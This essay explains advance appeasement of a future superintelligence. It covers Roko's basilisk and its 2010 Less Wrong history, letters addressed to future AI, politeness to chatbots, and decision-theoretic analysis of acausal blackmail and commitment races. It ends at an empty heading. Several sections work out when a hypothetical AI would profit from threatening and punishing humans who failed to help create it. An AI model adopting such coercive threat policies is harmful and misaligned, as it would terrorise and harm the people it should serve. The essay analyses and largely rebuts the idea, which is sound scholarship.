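# Appeasing a future superintelligence in advance, from Roko's basilisk to politeness toward chatbots

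## Acting now to please an AI that does not yet exist

Advance appeasement means doing something today to get better treatment from an artificial intelligence that one expects to hold power later. People usually have in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, so people who want to please it can't ask it what it would like. The best-known argument for appeasement dates from 2010, when a user called Roko suggested on Less Wrong, a community blog about rationality and AI, that a future AI might punish people who could have helped to create it but did not. A more common form, mostly meant as a joke, is saying "please" to a chatbot in case machines one day take over.

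### A donor, a writer and a user

The donor who funds AI research to escape punishment by a future superintelligence is hypothetical. Many retellings of Roko's post treat it as a fundraising pitch, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a 2015 article on Less Wrong, pointed out that they never cite anyone who used it as one. The nearest thing to a real case is the Basilisk Foundation, which outlined a plan in 2023 to pass on donations: 60% to the AI company OpenAI, 25% to the Allen Institute for AI and 15% to LaMDA, Google's language model. Bit Education's *The Basilisk Foundation* reported the plan in a cryptocurrency newsletter. The group called the punishment scenario highly improbable, so fear can hardly have been its main motive.

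In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2017) addressed a long text to future machines, giving "instrumental" reasons not to exterminate humanity, meaning reasons that should matter to an AI whatever its goals. Turchin wrote that the text needs no implementation beyond a future AI reading it early in its development. Turchin (2021) addressed a later version primarily to a non-friendly AI, since a benevolent one may not need persuading. That version also includes instructions to trust, if Turchin dies, the edition authorised by a person X, who is left unnamed for safety but whom Turchin expects the AI to identify.

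Some users thank chatbots "just in case". In a 2024 survey on ChatGPT's official Reddit forum, quoted in a Newsweek article that Magzter carries, one commenter reported always being nice in case AIs take over the world, and wrote, "I hope they remember that I was always nice to AI". It is hard to tell how serious such people are. A columnist for Deseret News (2024) asked a chatbot to be funnier and thanked it warmly for the bad jokes it produced. Worried that this would not be enough to earn mercy later, the columnist apologised the next day. The chatbot replied that it had no feelings to hurt, and the columnist thought someone plotting revenge would write the same thing.

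The donor, the writer and the user each have an answer, however vague, to the four questions that define advance appeasement: whom the act addresses, what the person does, how the future AI would learn of it, and what the person expects in return.

| | Donor | Writer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The particular superintelligence that the donor fears | Any future AI, hostile ones first | Whichever AIs end up in charge |
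| Act | Gives money | Publishes arguments | Says "please" and "thank you" |
| How the AI would learn of it | Payment records, or a prediction of what the donor would do | Reads the text | Remembers the conversation, or inherits a record of it |
| Return | Escape from punishment | Humanity's survival | Mercy, or a good name |

The main difficulty is getting the gesture to the future AI. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity, is meant to end up in the text that developers use to train AI models. A promotional release from XPR Media advertises a more deliberate method, a public ledger called RokoProof where people record their support in case a superintelligence ever audits the archives. Thanking a chatbot depends on more steps. Today's chatbot is probably not the system that will hold power, so a record of the thanks has to survive and the later system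 has to care about it.

The donor's case is the strangest, because the AI might not need a record. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, an essay by a Less Wrong user who takes the danger seriously, describes several ways a future AI might find people who defied it. It could scan the internet for traces of them. It could also simulate roughly average human minds thinking the same thoughts, calibrated with data gathered on its planet, or simulate whole classes of people in similar positions. If simulation worked well enough, keeping quiet would offer no protection. That is a very large assumption, since nobody has demonstrated the power to reconstruct individual choices.

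If Turchin's arguments persuade an AI, other people would survive along with Turchin, whereas the donor and the user hope for a personal benefit. Turchin is a borderline appeaser for this reason, and also because an AI that found the arguments sound would spare humanity out of self-interest rather than to repay a favour.

### Courtesy, concern and obedience

Many people are polite to chatbots for reasons other than appeasement. One way to separate the motives is to imagine that a person becomes certain no powerful future AI will ever learn how they behaved. Most polite users would presumably stay polite, while someone acting only to appease such an AI would have no reason to continue.

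Habit is one reason people are polite to chatbots. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Nathan Bos, who studies relations between humans and AI at Johns Hopkins University, attributes saying "thank you" to a well-mannered Michigan upbringing, but says "please" because it marks what follows as a request and so makes a good prompt. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls politeness to AI a sign of respect for oneself, and worries that people who bark at machines will start barking at each other. *Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026) similarly argues that the case for politeness "has nothing to do with the AI".

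The Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, considered both the precaution and the character-based reason. It compared the precaution with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward or loss should settle what one believes. The outcome feared from AI is very bad but finite, so more likely concerns can outweigh it. The institute found that there is likely no compelling argument from probability, because the chance is tiny and saying "please" probably changes little. That seems right but incomplete, because saying "please" also takes almost no effort, and even a very small expected benefit can outweigh that. The institute was more persuaded by the idea that how people treat AI is partly about themselves.

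Concern for an AI's welfare is a different motive from appeasement. Someone who thinks a present-day chatbot might be able to suffer is kind for its sake and expects nothing in return. This person would still be kind if AI never gained any power, even though appeasement would then be pointless.

*Should Students Be Polite to AI?* (Ross, 2026) describes a policy of Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, against extreme and repeated cruelty to its models "with no discernible purpose". The rule took effect on 12 November 2026 and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. A user who holds back an insult for fear of breaking this rule is obeying a company that already exists and can enforce its terms. The case of a donor who gives money to please a future AI is less clear, because a company receives the money in the meantime.

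People mix these motives. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported a December 2024 survey in which most respondents were polite to AI and only 12% gave a possible robot uprising as a reason.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and playing it against a copy

The writer and the user rely on ordinary cause and effect, hoping that an AI will later take account of what they say now. The donor fears a policy of punishment that affects people before the AI exists. The reasons anyone takes that fear seriously come from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, and in particular from one famous game.

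In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's move, whether to cooperate or defect. With dollar payoffs it looks like this:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 each | You $0, other $15 |
| You defect | You $15, other $0 | $1 each |

Defecting gets you $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. Defecting pays better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each.

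If the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same mind and the same information, the copy will reason as you do and make the same move. (*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* cautions that sympathy for your copy can affect how you judge this example, so we assume that each player cares only about their own dollars.) The $15 and $0 outcomes can no longer happen. You each get $10 if you both cooperate or $1 if you both defect, so cooperation looks like the obvious choice.

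Causal decision theory, the standard view among decision theorists, still recommends defecting. It recommends the act with the best causal effects, and your move has no causal effect on the copy's. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) puts this step in the player's words: "My action will not affect that of my twin." Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 10*p* dollars on average. Defecting is worth 15*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1, which is higher by 4*p* + 1 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so you both defect and get $1 each.

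The arithmetic is correct, but there is a dispute over whether *p* can be held fixed while you consider your two options. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two senses of independence. Two things are causally independent if neither influences the other, and probabilistically independent if learning one leaves your confidence in the other unchanged. Your move and the copy's move are causally but not probabilistically independent, because once you learn that you have cooperated, you know that the copy has too.

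Logical decision theory is a family of rules that treat this link as something to act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Less Wrong, proposed timeless decision theory; the cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory; functional decision theory is a later relative. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) boils the functional version down to one instruction: pick the option that you would want every copy of your decision function to pick. A decision function is simply the procedure that turns a situation into a choice. In the paper's notation, the agent picks the setting *d* that gives the highest value of

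E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d*)],

where *U* is the payoff, *D̃* is the decision rule itself, and "do" means setting that rule by hand and seeing what follows. A causal decision theorist changes only their own move in the imagined scenario and leaves the copy alone. A functional decision theorist changes the rule, and because the copy runs the same rule, both moves change together. Setting it to "cooperate" yields $10 and setting it to "defect" yields $1, so the functional agent cooperates.

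Cooperation can also be the better choice when the players are not exact copies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a player whose choice matches yours 80% of the time. With the dollar payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × $10 = $8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $15 = $3.80. If the choices match with probability *q*, cooperating is better on average only when 10*q* is greater than *q* + 15(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above 62.5%. Against an opponent whose decision function is unrelated to yours, the functional agent defects like anyone else. The theory therefore doesn't recommend cooperating with everyone, and a human and a superintelligence are far from being copies.

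The idea is clear for exact copies but becomes less clear as agents differ more, and even near-copies may cause trouble. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that one version of the theory, in which an agent considers what setting its own algorithm would logically cause, does not reliably produce cooperation between two realistic agents whose algorithms are similar but distinct. According to the same post, a version based on conditional probabilities does better. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* says that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality.

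The copy argument does not require the two players to move at the same time. One could choose today and the other in fifty years, as long as each can predict the other well enough. Acausal trade is cooperation of this kind, between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of the other.

### Precommitment, threats and promises

Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can use a more familiar method, precommitment, which means binding oneself beforehand to an action that one would otherwise have no reason to take when the time comes. Before the game, they could sign a contract that fines any defector $6. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring $9 instead of $15, which is less than the $10 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector would lose $5, while cooperating would bring $0. Even a causal decision theorist would be glad to sign the contract and would then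 cooperate.

The problem is harder without a contract. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who had worked on nuclear deterrence, published a puzzle about an eccentric billionaire and a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire offers you $1 million if, when midnight comes, you sincerely plan to drink it the next afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and the money will be in your account before the afternoon. Kavka thought a rational person could not win the prize, because you know you will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, and you can't sincerely intend what you know you won't do. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought that if forming the intention makes your life go better overall, even counting the day of illness, it is rational to form it and then drink.

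A superintelligence that wanted to influence people living before it would be in much the same position. By the time it could punish the donor or reward the user, they would already have acted. To follow through, a causal decision theorist needs a binding device put in place before the other party decides. Logical decision theorists broadly agree with Gauthier. Under updateless decision theory, for instance, an agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do in each situation it might observe, and follows it even when a single step looks pointless on its own.

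An agent that can bind itself can keep a promise after getting what it wanted in return, and it can also carry out a threat that no longer does it any good. Both are conditional plans. A threat is a plan to make someone worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other, while a promise is a plan to make them better off.

The difference between a threat and an offer depends on how each compares with never having dealt with the person making it. Suppose a racketeer wants $10 from a shopkeeper and will otherwise smash a $100 window. Paying leaves the shopkeeper $90 better off than refusing. The same is true if a glazier asks $10 for an improvement worth $100 to the shop. But the shopkeeper is worse off for having met the racketeer whether or not they pay, whereas meeting the glazier leaves them $90 better off if they pay and no worse off if they refuse.

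The donor plainly fears a threat, but the user who hopes for mercy could be responding to either a threat or a promise. If a future AI hurt people because they had been rude, it would be carrying out a threat. If it were going to harm everyone for other reasons and spared the polite, it would be doing something closer to keeping a promise. The distinction affects how to respond, because a person who credibly refuses to give in to threats leaves a blackmailer little reason to make one, while a person who turns down every promise just misses out on the trades.

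## What Roko argued in 2010 and how people reacted

Roko described a threat from a benevolent AI. On 23 July 2010 Roko, then a prolific and respected contributor to Less Wrong, published the post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" there. Yudkowsky soon deleted it, and most people who know of the argument learned of it second-hand. One of the longer surviving extracts is in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' website openly hostile to Less Wrong.

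The altruists in the title were people who gave money to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. A day earlier, Roko had written about how hard it was to give everything to this cause without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. Some donors to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had partners who threatened to leave them over their donations. In the new post, Roko proposed a solution for these donors, but in doing so he raised a much worse problem.

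### The argument step by step

Roko wrote densely and kept adding to the argument in the comments. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will one day build a superintelligence with humanity's interests at heart. Roko had in mind an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed: to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.
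2. This AI would want to have existed sooner, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved many of them.
3. It can reason acausally, in the way that logical decision theories allow. It can therefore treat its policy as influencing anyone who predicted that policy, including people who lived before it.
4. Some people alive now can predict the AI well enough for its policy to affect what they do.
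5. So the AI may have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk and did not give all their disposable income to reducing it.

Roko stated his conclusion tentatively. He wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" of this kind, and asked readers to take the idea into account even if they thought it only 1% likely. Some months later he estimated the risk at about 1 in 500.

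A benevolent AI would do something so cruel because it would wish it had existed sooner. If the threat brought the AI into being a single day earlier, that might save 150,000 lives, and someone who only counted lives might accept the torment of a thousand donors in exchange. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but he thought a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they do, would commit just this sort of injustice.

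The argument also assumes that a simulated copy of a person is that person. Many of the donors would be dead by the time the AI arrived, so it would have to punish simulations of them. A donor who regards a copy as somebody else might pity it but would have nothing to fear personally. Yudkowsky holds that a faithful copy of you is you, and according to RationalWiki's article, many of the people upset by the basilisk seem to agree. Donors still alive when the AI arrived would be in danger whatever they thought about copies.

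### Alice and Bob

A simple model shows how the conclusion is meant to follow. Alice is alive today. Bob is a program that nobody will run until many years from now, but Alice already has his complete source code and can work out exactly what he will do. Bob would like Alice to leave him money. Suppose that the gift is $1,000, that Bob can do something to Alice as bad as losing $10,000, and that doing it would cost him $10. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

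| | Alice leaves the money | Alice leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob ignores what Alice did | Alice −$1,000, Bob +$1,000 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |
| Bob punishes Alice if she left nothing | Alice −$1,000, Bob +$1,000 | Alice −$10,000, Bob −$10 |

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he can't blackmail Alice. By the time he is running, she has already made her choice, and punishing her would cost him $10 and gain him nothing. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

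Bob reasons differently if he follows timeless or updateless decision theory. He notices that Alice, when she predicted his choice, did the same calculation he is doing now. Both calculations must give the same answer, as with the copy in the prisoner's dilemma. If the answer is "ignore", Alice foresaw that and kept her $1,000. If it is "punish", she foresaw that and had good reason to pay $1,000 to avoid losing $10,000. Bob therefore decides to punish her if she doesn't pay. If Alice responds as he expects, he collects the money and never has to spend the $10.

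This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts it. Bob never sends Alice a message, and he doesn't exist when she gives in.

Alice has to think it reasonably likely that Bob will exist. If the probability is *p*, leaving nothing costs her 10,000*p* dollars on average, so paying makes sense only when *p* is above 10%. A harsher punishment lowers that threshold. If Bob could do something as bad as losing $10 million, a probability above 1 in 10,000 would be enough, which is why the argument resembles Pascal's wager.

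The model favors Roko's argument in an important way by assuming access to source code. Nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence, and people have at best a rough idea of what someone might build. Whether Bob would follow through if Alice refused to pay is a separate question.

### Who was supposedly in danger

Roko expected a "living hell" for a large fraction of the people who were working to reduce existential risk, perhaps the less generous half. Even a donor who gave away a tenth of their income could be in danger. He expected a pleasant future for people who were ignoring existential risk, so someone who had never heard of AI risk would be safe. Many retellings extend the threat to everyone who fails to help the AI.

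This follows from the model, though it seems to get justice backwards. A threat can only influence people who foresee it. The neighbour never imagined the AI, so punishing the neighbour could not have produced any donations. The donor did imagine it, or at least could have. By the same logic, people who had thought specifically about an AI that punishes were the most exposed, because they had the best chance of predicting it.

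Roko saw that fear would make this worse. Threats work on someone who gives more money to avoid punishment, so the AI has more reason to threaten them. He called this "nasty", and then published the argument on a forum full of people who knew about existential risk. Some commenters complained that just reading the post had made them more likely targets.

The name comes from this supposed danger to readers. A user called jimrandomh compared the idea to a "basilisk", an image that kills people who look at it, from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story *BLIT*. For some months Less Wrong users called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post", and in early 2011 another user, cousin_it, coined "Roko's basilisk". If the argument worked, it would be an information hazard, meaning information that harms people by being known. It would be unusual because it would harm the reader, rather than help the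 reader harm others, as instructions for making a nerve agent might.

### A reason not to build the AI

Roko meant this as an objection to building an AI guided by CEV. He reasoned that if a supposedly ideal AI would torture its own supporters, its designers had chosen the wrong ideal. One commenter pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

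Both Roko's argument and the popular version start from the claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who did not help. The popular version adds the assumption that the AI will be built, so you had better help. Roko assumed that people could still choose what to build, and he concluded that they should build something else.

The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* leaves out that choice. In its version, Roko asked what to do if we are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming, when helping it would make humans obsolete and not helping it might bring eternal punishment. RationalWiki's article contains both versions. It opens by describing the basilisk as a reason to fund AI development and mentions only much further down that Roko wanted to change the AI's goal.

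Roko may have added to the confusion, because he also offered individual donors a way to escape punishment, the "Quantum Billionaire Trick". It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor firmly resolves to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buys a ticket. In some branch the ticket wins and the donor funds the research on a huge scale. Roko thought this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain, for the price of a ticket. When someone asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

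It is hard to see why the AI would be satisfied with this, since lotteries pay out less than they take in. If a $2 ticket returns $1 in prizes on average, then across all the branches the AI's builders would receive half of what they would have got if the donor had given them the $2 directly. The trick might still make sense if we also assume that one enormous donation in one branch would do far more good than small donations in all of them.

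### Five years of silence

In a furious reply, which Singler (2018) dates to 24 July in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote whole sentences in capital letters. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threat. Even without a formal proof, he thought the right policy was obviously to take part in acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to invite the threat would know enough about a future AI to make the threat work, and wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

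Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki's article. He wrote in a notice that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this alone would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped. Roko deleted the rest of his posts and comments and left the site.

The ban on discussing the topic lasted more than five years, until October 2015. Moderators removed comments from old threads, many of which contained arguments against the basilisk. This made it harder for anyone seriously frightened by the idea to find out why most people thought it was wrong.

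One angry user responded to the ban with blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post. The emails would be meant to provoke harmful regulation, and so make the end of the world very slightly more likely. Moderators took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't give in, which was consistent with his advice not to give in to blackmail from a superintelligence.

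In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about an AI guided by CEV. He had been shocked that somebody who believed they had found an idea that would get readers tortured had promptly posted it in public. He also worried that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and he saw no reason to take the chance because nobody would gain anything from reading about it. He pointed out that in Langford's story, the people who spray the deadly image on walls are the villains. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and that he should have made clear that he did not accept the argument. Elsewhere he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

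This explanation mostly fits what he wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that the threat could work. But he also warned then that Roko might have given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". Outsiders who read that warning and knew about the deleted post and the ban had some excuse for thinking the argument had scared him.

### How the story spread

The ban made the basilisk famous. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's page on Less Wrong about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it, and said that people there really believed this. The passage later grew into its own article. Because Less Wrong users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki, which was hostile to Less Wrong, was the main place to read about it for several years.

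In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He argued that the idea could harm only people who had already accepted Yudkowsky's way of thinking, and asserted, without naming anyone, that at least some Less Wrong members had. The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk later that year, in the hidden text of a strip about AI. Yudkowsky joked that if we can deduce anything about future superintelligences, it is that they condemn people who talk about Roko's basilisk to "an eternity of forum posts about Roko's Basilisk".

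The musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and described her as doomed to eternal torture by an AI but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in the original post, made the same pun and contacted her. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and they began a relationship. According to the press release for a later Grimes song, "We Appreciate Power", future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported the AIs' message and would be less likely to delete the listeners' offspring. This is a clear example of advance appeasement, although nobody seems to have meant it seriously.

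Television writers also used the popular version of the argument. In an episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because he expects future digital overlords to punish those who didn't help them. He is probably the best-known example, real or fictional, of someone working on an AI for this reason.

Critics still use the story against Yudkowsky, although he rejected the argument within about a day of its appearance. In a scathing New Statesman (2025) piece on his warnings that AI will kill everyone, the writer denied that he was a serious person and mentioned the basilisk's origin on his forum and the joke about it that brought Musk and Grimes together.

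### Did anyone believe it?

The best-known evidence of distress is Roko's report that the idea of an AI that punishes had severely worried one person at the Singularity Institute, to the point of "terrible nightmares", and that this person wanted to remain anonymous. Some readers have taken this for Yudkowsky's own testimony, because he quoted it at the top of his reply. Roko was an intern at the institute and could well have known the person, so the report is plausible, but it is second-hand. The person was also already worried before Roko posted anything, so the report isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that the post had damaged its readers. Yudkowsky gave no details to support that claim.

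Roko's own reaction is better documented. A few months after leaving Less Wrong, he came back briefly and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", including transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and superintelligence. He regretted finding the link that had led him to think about them, and he later tried to leave the site's ideas behind altogether. By 2020 he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and arguing that it failed for the same reason.

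RationalWiki's editors began to get emails from distressed Less Wrong readers who wanted help with an idea that Less Wrong refused to discuss. The editors wrote a section of advice for them, which included arguments against the basilisk and a suggestion to see a therapist if the anxiety persisted. They didn't say how many emails they received. Although they had good reason to enjoy a story that embarrassed Less Wrong, they probably wouldn't have written pages of reassurance if nobody had asked for it.

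Numbers come from a 2016 survey of people connected with Less Wrong, which asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk":

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but only as a general worrier | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious | 1,275 | 79.4% |

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all Less Wrong readers. The question was also so broad that one uneasy evening in six years would have been enough for a "yes". The result is compatible with the impression of Gwern, a writer and long-standing Less Wrong user, that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. Gwern found it funny that so many outsiders claimed to know how the basilisk affected people when they knew nobody it had affected and were talking to people it hadn't.

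A few people did say publicly that they took the basilisk seriously. According to RationalWiki's article, Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, told an online political circle in 2013 that people were foolish not to. The article also describes Less Wrong posters who tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them.

There is even less evidence that anyone changed what they did. In the popular version, people donate out of fear, but no such donor has been found. One anxious Less Wrong user wrote that because of the basilisk, they would not work on making AI safe even if they could. Their fear had the opposite effect from the one the AI supposedly wants, and one much closer to what Roko had predicted. People who erased their traces to hide from the AI wouldn't be helping to build it either.

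### The Zizians

The most serious claims about the basilisk's influence concern the Zizians, a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota. LaSota had been part of the San Francisco Bay Area rationalist community, which grew up around Less Wrong. Beam (2025) reported in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* that six people were dead and that LaSota and some of her followers were in jail.

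The headline goes further than LaSota's charges in Maryland. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that the federal prosecution there is a gun case in which LaSota, the group's alleged leader, will represent herself. Prosecutors have charged other people over deaths. Teresa Youngblut is awaiting trial over the fatal shooting of a US border agent and could face the death penalty if convicted, Keays (2026) reported from Vermont in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. A Pennsylvania prosecutor has charged a member of the group with killing her parents in 2022, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). The courts have yet to decide these allegations.

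LaSota's own writing shows her interest in the basilisk. In a blog post that Beam quoted, she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe.

In Roko's scenario, a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. LaSota described almost the reverse, in which hostile AIs punish someone for trying to save it at all, so she would have had to stop trying if she had wanted to appease them.

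Roko's post doesn't explain why anyone in the Zizians later picked up a gun, and the group had many other unusual beliefs. According to The Nation (2025), its members justified their actions by appealing at different times to anarchism, libertarianism and veganism. Mojave's *The Zizians*, a hostile account, discusses the basilisk as one part of the group's philosophy, along with functional decision theory and a theory about the two hemispheres of the brain. Isolation and lack of sleep can also harm people whatever they believe about AI, and Mojave accuses the group of cult tactics such as cutting members off from people who might have supported them and teaching a technique for sleeping with half the brain at a time.

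Rationalists trying to explain what happened have also pointed to causes other than the basilisk. Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* repeats a remark from the Times in which Yudkowsky said that some of the odd people the community attracted had turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way". Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, gave Beam an explanation less flattering to the community. Many of its members expect AI either to solve every problem or to kill everybody, and Salamon thought this all-or-nothing belief was already "a chunk of the way" toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

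## Whether a future AI would carry out such a threat

Roko's AI would punish people after they had decided whether to help it. By then it would already exist, so punishing them would use resources without bringing about its creation any sooner. Commenters on Less Wrong made this objection to Roko in 2010. For this reason, an AI that follows causal decision theory would not carry out the threat. For an AI that follows a logical decision theory, the answer depends on how people would respond to the threat and how much they can know about the AI.

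### What the AI gains and loses

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, helping the AI lowers a person's payoff by 10 and raises the AI's by 50, while punishment lowers the person's payoff by 100 and the AI's by 1. The AI can either punish refusers or never punish anyone, and the person can either comply if threatened or always refuse.

| | Person complies if threatened | Person always refuses |
|---|---|---|
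| AI punishes refusers | Person −10, AI +50 | Person −100, AI −1 |
| AI never punishes | Person 0, AI 0 | Person 0, AI 0 |

The bottom row is all zeros because someone who helps only under threat gives nothing to an AI that doesn't threaten.

Like the causal version of Bob, the program that wanted Alice's money, a causal AI would not punish refusers, because doing so would reduce its payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. It could still punish them if its builders had programmed it to do so in advance, or if it wanted to frighten living people whose help it still needed. The second case is an ordinary threat, which an AI that already held power would have little use for.

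A logical AI compares whole policies, as Bob did. Against someone who complies if threatened, a policy of punishing is worth 50 and never punishing is worth nothing. Yudkowsky conceded this in his 2014 comments on Reddit, where he noted that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge the first obvious reason the basilisk would never work.

Philosophers have not shown that causal decision theory is correct. Its main academic rival is evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had done. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decades of debate between the two have produced no consensus. Nobody knows which theory a superintelligence would follow.

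A commenter on the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* pointed out a conflict between the AI's motive, which is to save lives by arriving early, and its plan to punish simulations of the dead. If the AI can recreate dead people accurately, it can also bring back everyone who died waiting, so the delay did much less harm. If it can't, it would be tormenting strangers who merely share some details with the donors. The commenter suggested that the AI might avoid this problem if it can copy only people who are still alive when it arrives, or whose brains someone has preserved. The threat would then reach far fewer people. For everyone else, either the AI's gain of 50 shrinks or it punishes the wrong person.

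### Which policy comes first

If the AI knows that a person always refuses, it gets −1 from punishing them and 0 from not punishing them, so it has no reason to threaten them. If the person knows that the AI punishes refusers, they get −10 from complying and −100 from refusing, so they comply. Both outcomes are stable, since neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. We can't tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect.

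*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* offers refusal as a refutation that grants every premise: just precommit to not letting the basilisk affect your choices. This is good advice if the AI can recognise people who mean it, but it leaves little room for doubt. Let *r* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a person will refuse. A policy of punishing is then worth

50(1 − *r*) − *r* = 50 − 51*r*,

which is positive unless *r* is above about 98%. An AI that couldn't tell people apart would profit from threatening everyone if more than one person in 51 gave in. The steadfast would then suffer for the weakness of others. If it could tell them apart, it would threaten only those who give in, and would never need to punish anybody.

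These thresholds depend heavily on the invented payoffs. If compliance gained the AI only 5, more than one person in six would have to give in. Still, no donor is known to have paid out of fear, so an AI that had threatened everyone would have a great many people to punish and would have gained almost nothing. In his original reply to Roko, Yudkowsky also suggested that a benevolent AI could deliberately cancel out the effects of anything people did because of a real threat. That would reduce the 50 in the table to 0, so no blackmailer could profit.

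Because there are two stable outcomes, each side wants to settle its policy first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general problem for agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created their options. Kokotajlo called such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

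People's choices will already be in the past when a future AI arrives, but which side commits first depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. As Kokotajlo explained, each agent learns about the other on its own timeline and yields to any commitments it discovers before making its own. An AI that studied human behaviour before choosing a policy would find a world full of refusers and adapt to them. If the AI instead fixed its policy before looking, a person who imagined it in enough detail, without having settled on refusal, would be the one to adapt. This makes some sense of Yudkowsky's angry advice not to think about blackmailers in detail.

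The worst result comes when both sides commit without first learning what the other will do. The person loses 100 and the AI loses 1 for no gain, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo thought this might be a serious danger between powerful AIs.

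The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days the author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the more modest claim that the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster.

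People are bad at binding themselves to future choices. When Kokotajlo first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't really commit to anything. But people facing Roko's AI have an advantage over drivers in a game of Chicken, because they can refuse by carrying on as usual, which nearly everyone does without having heard of the threat.

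### The case for refusing to pay

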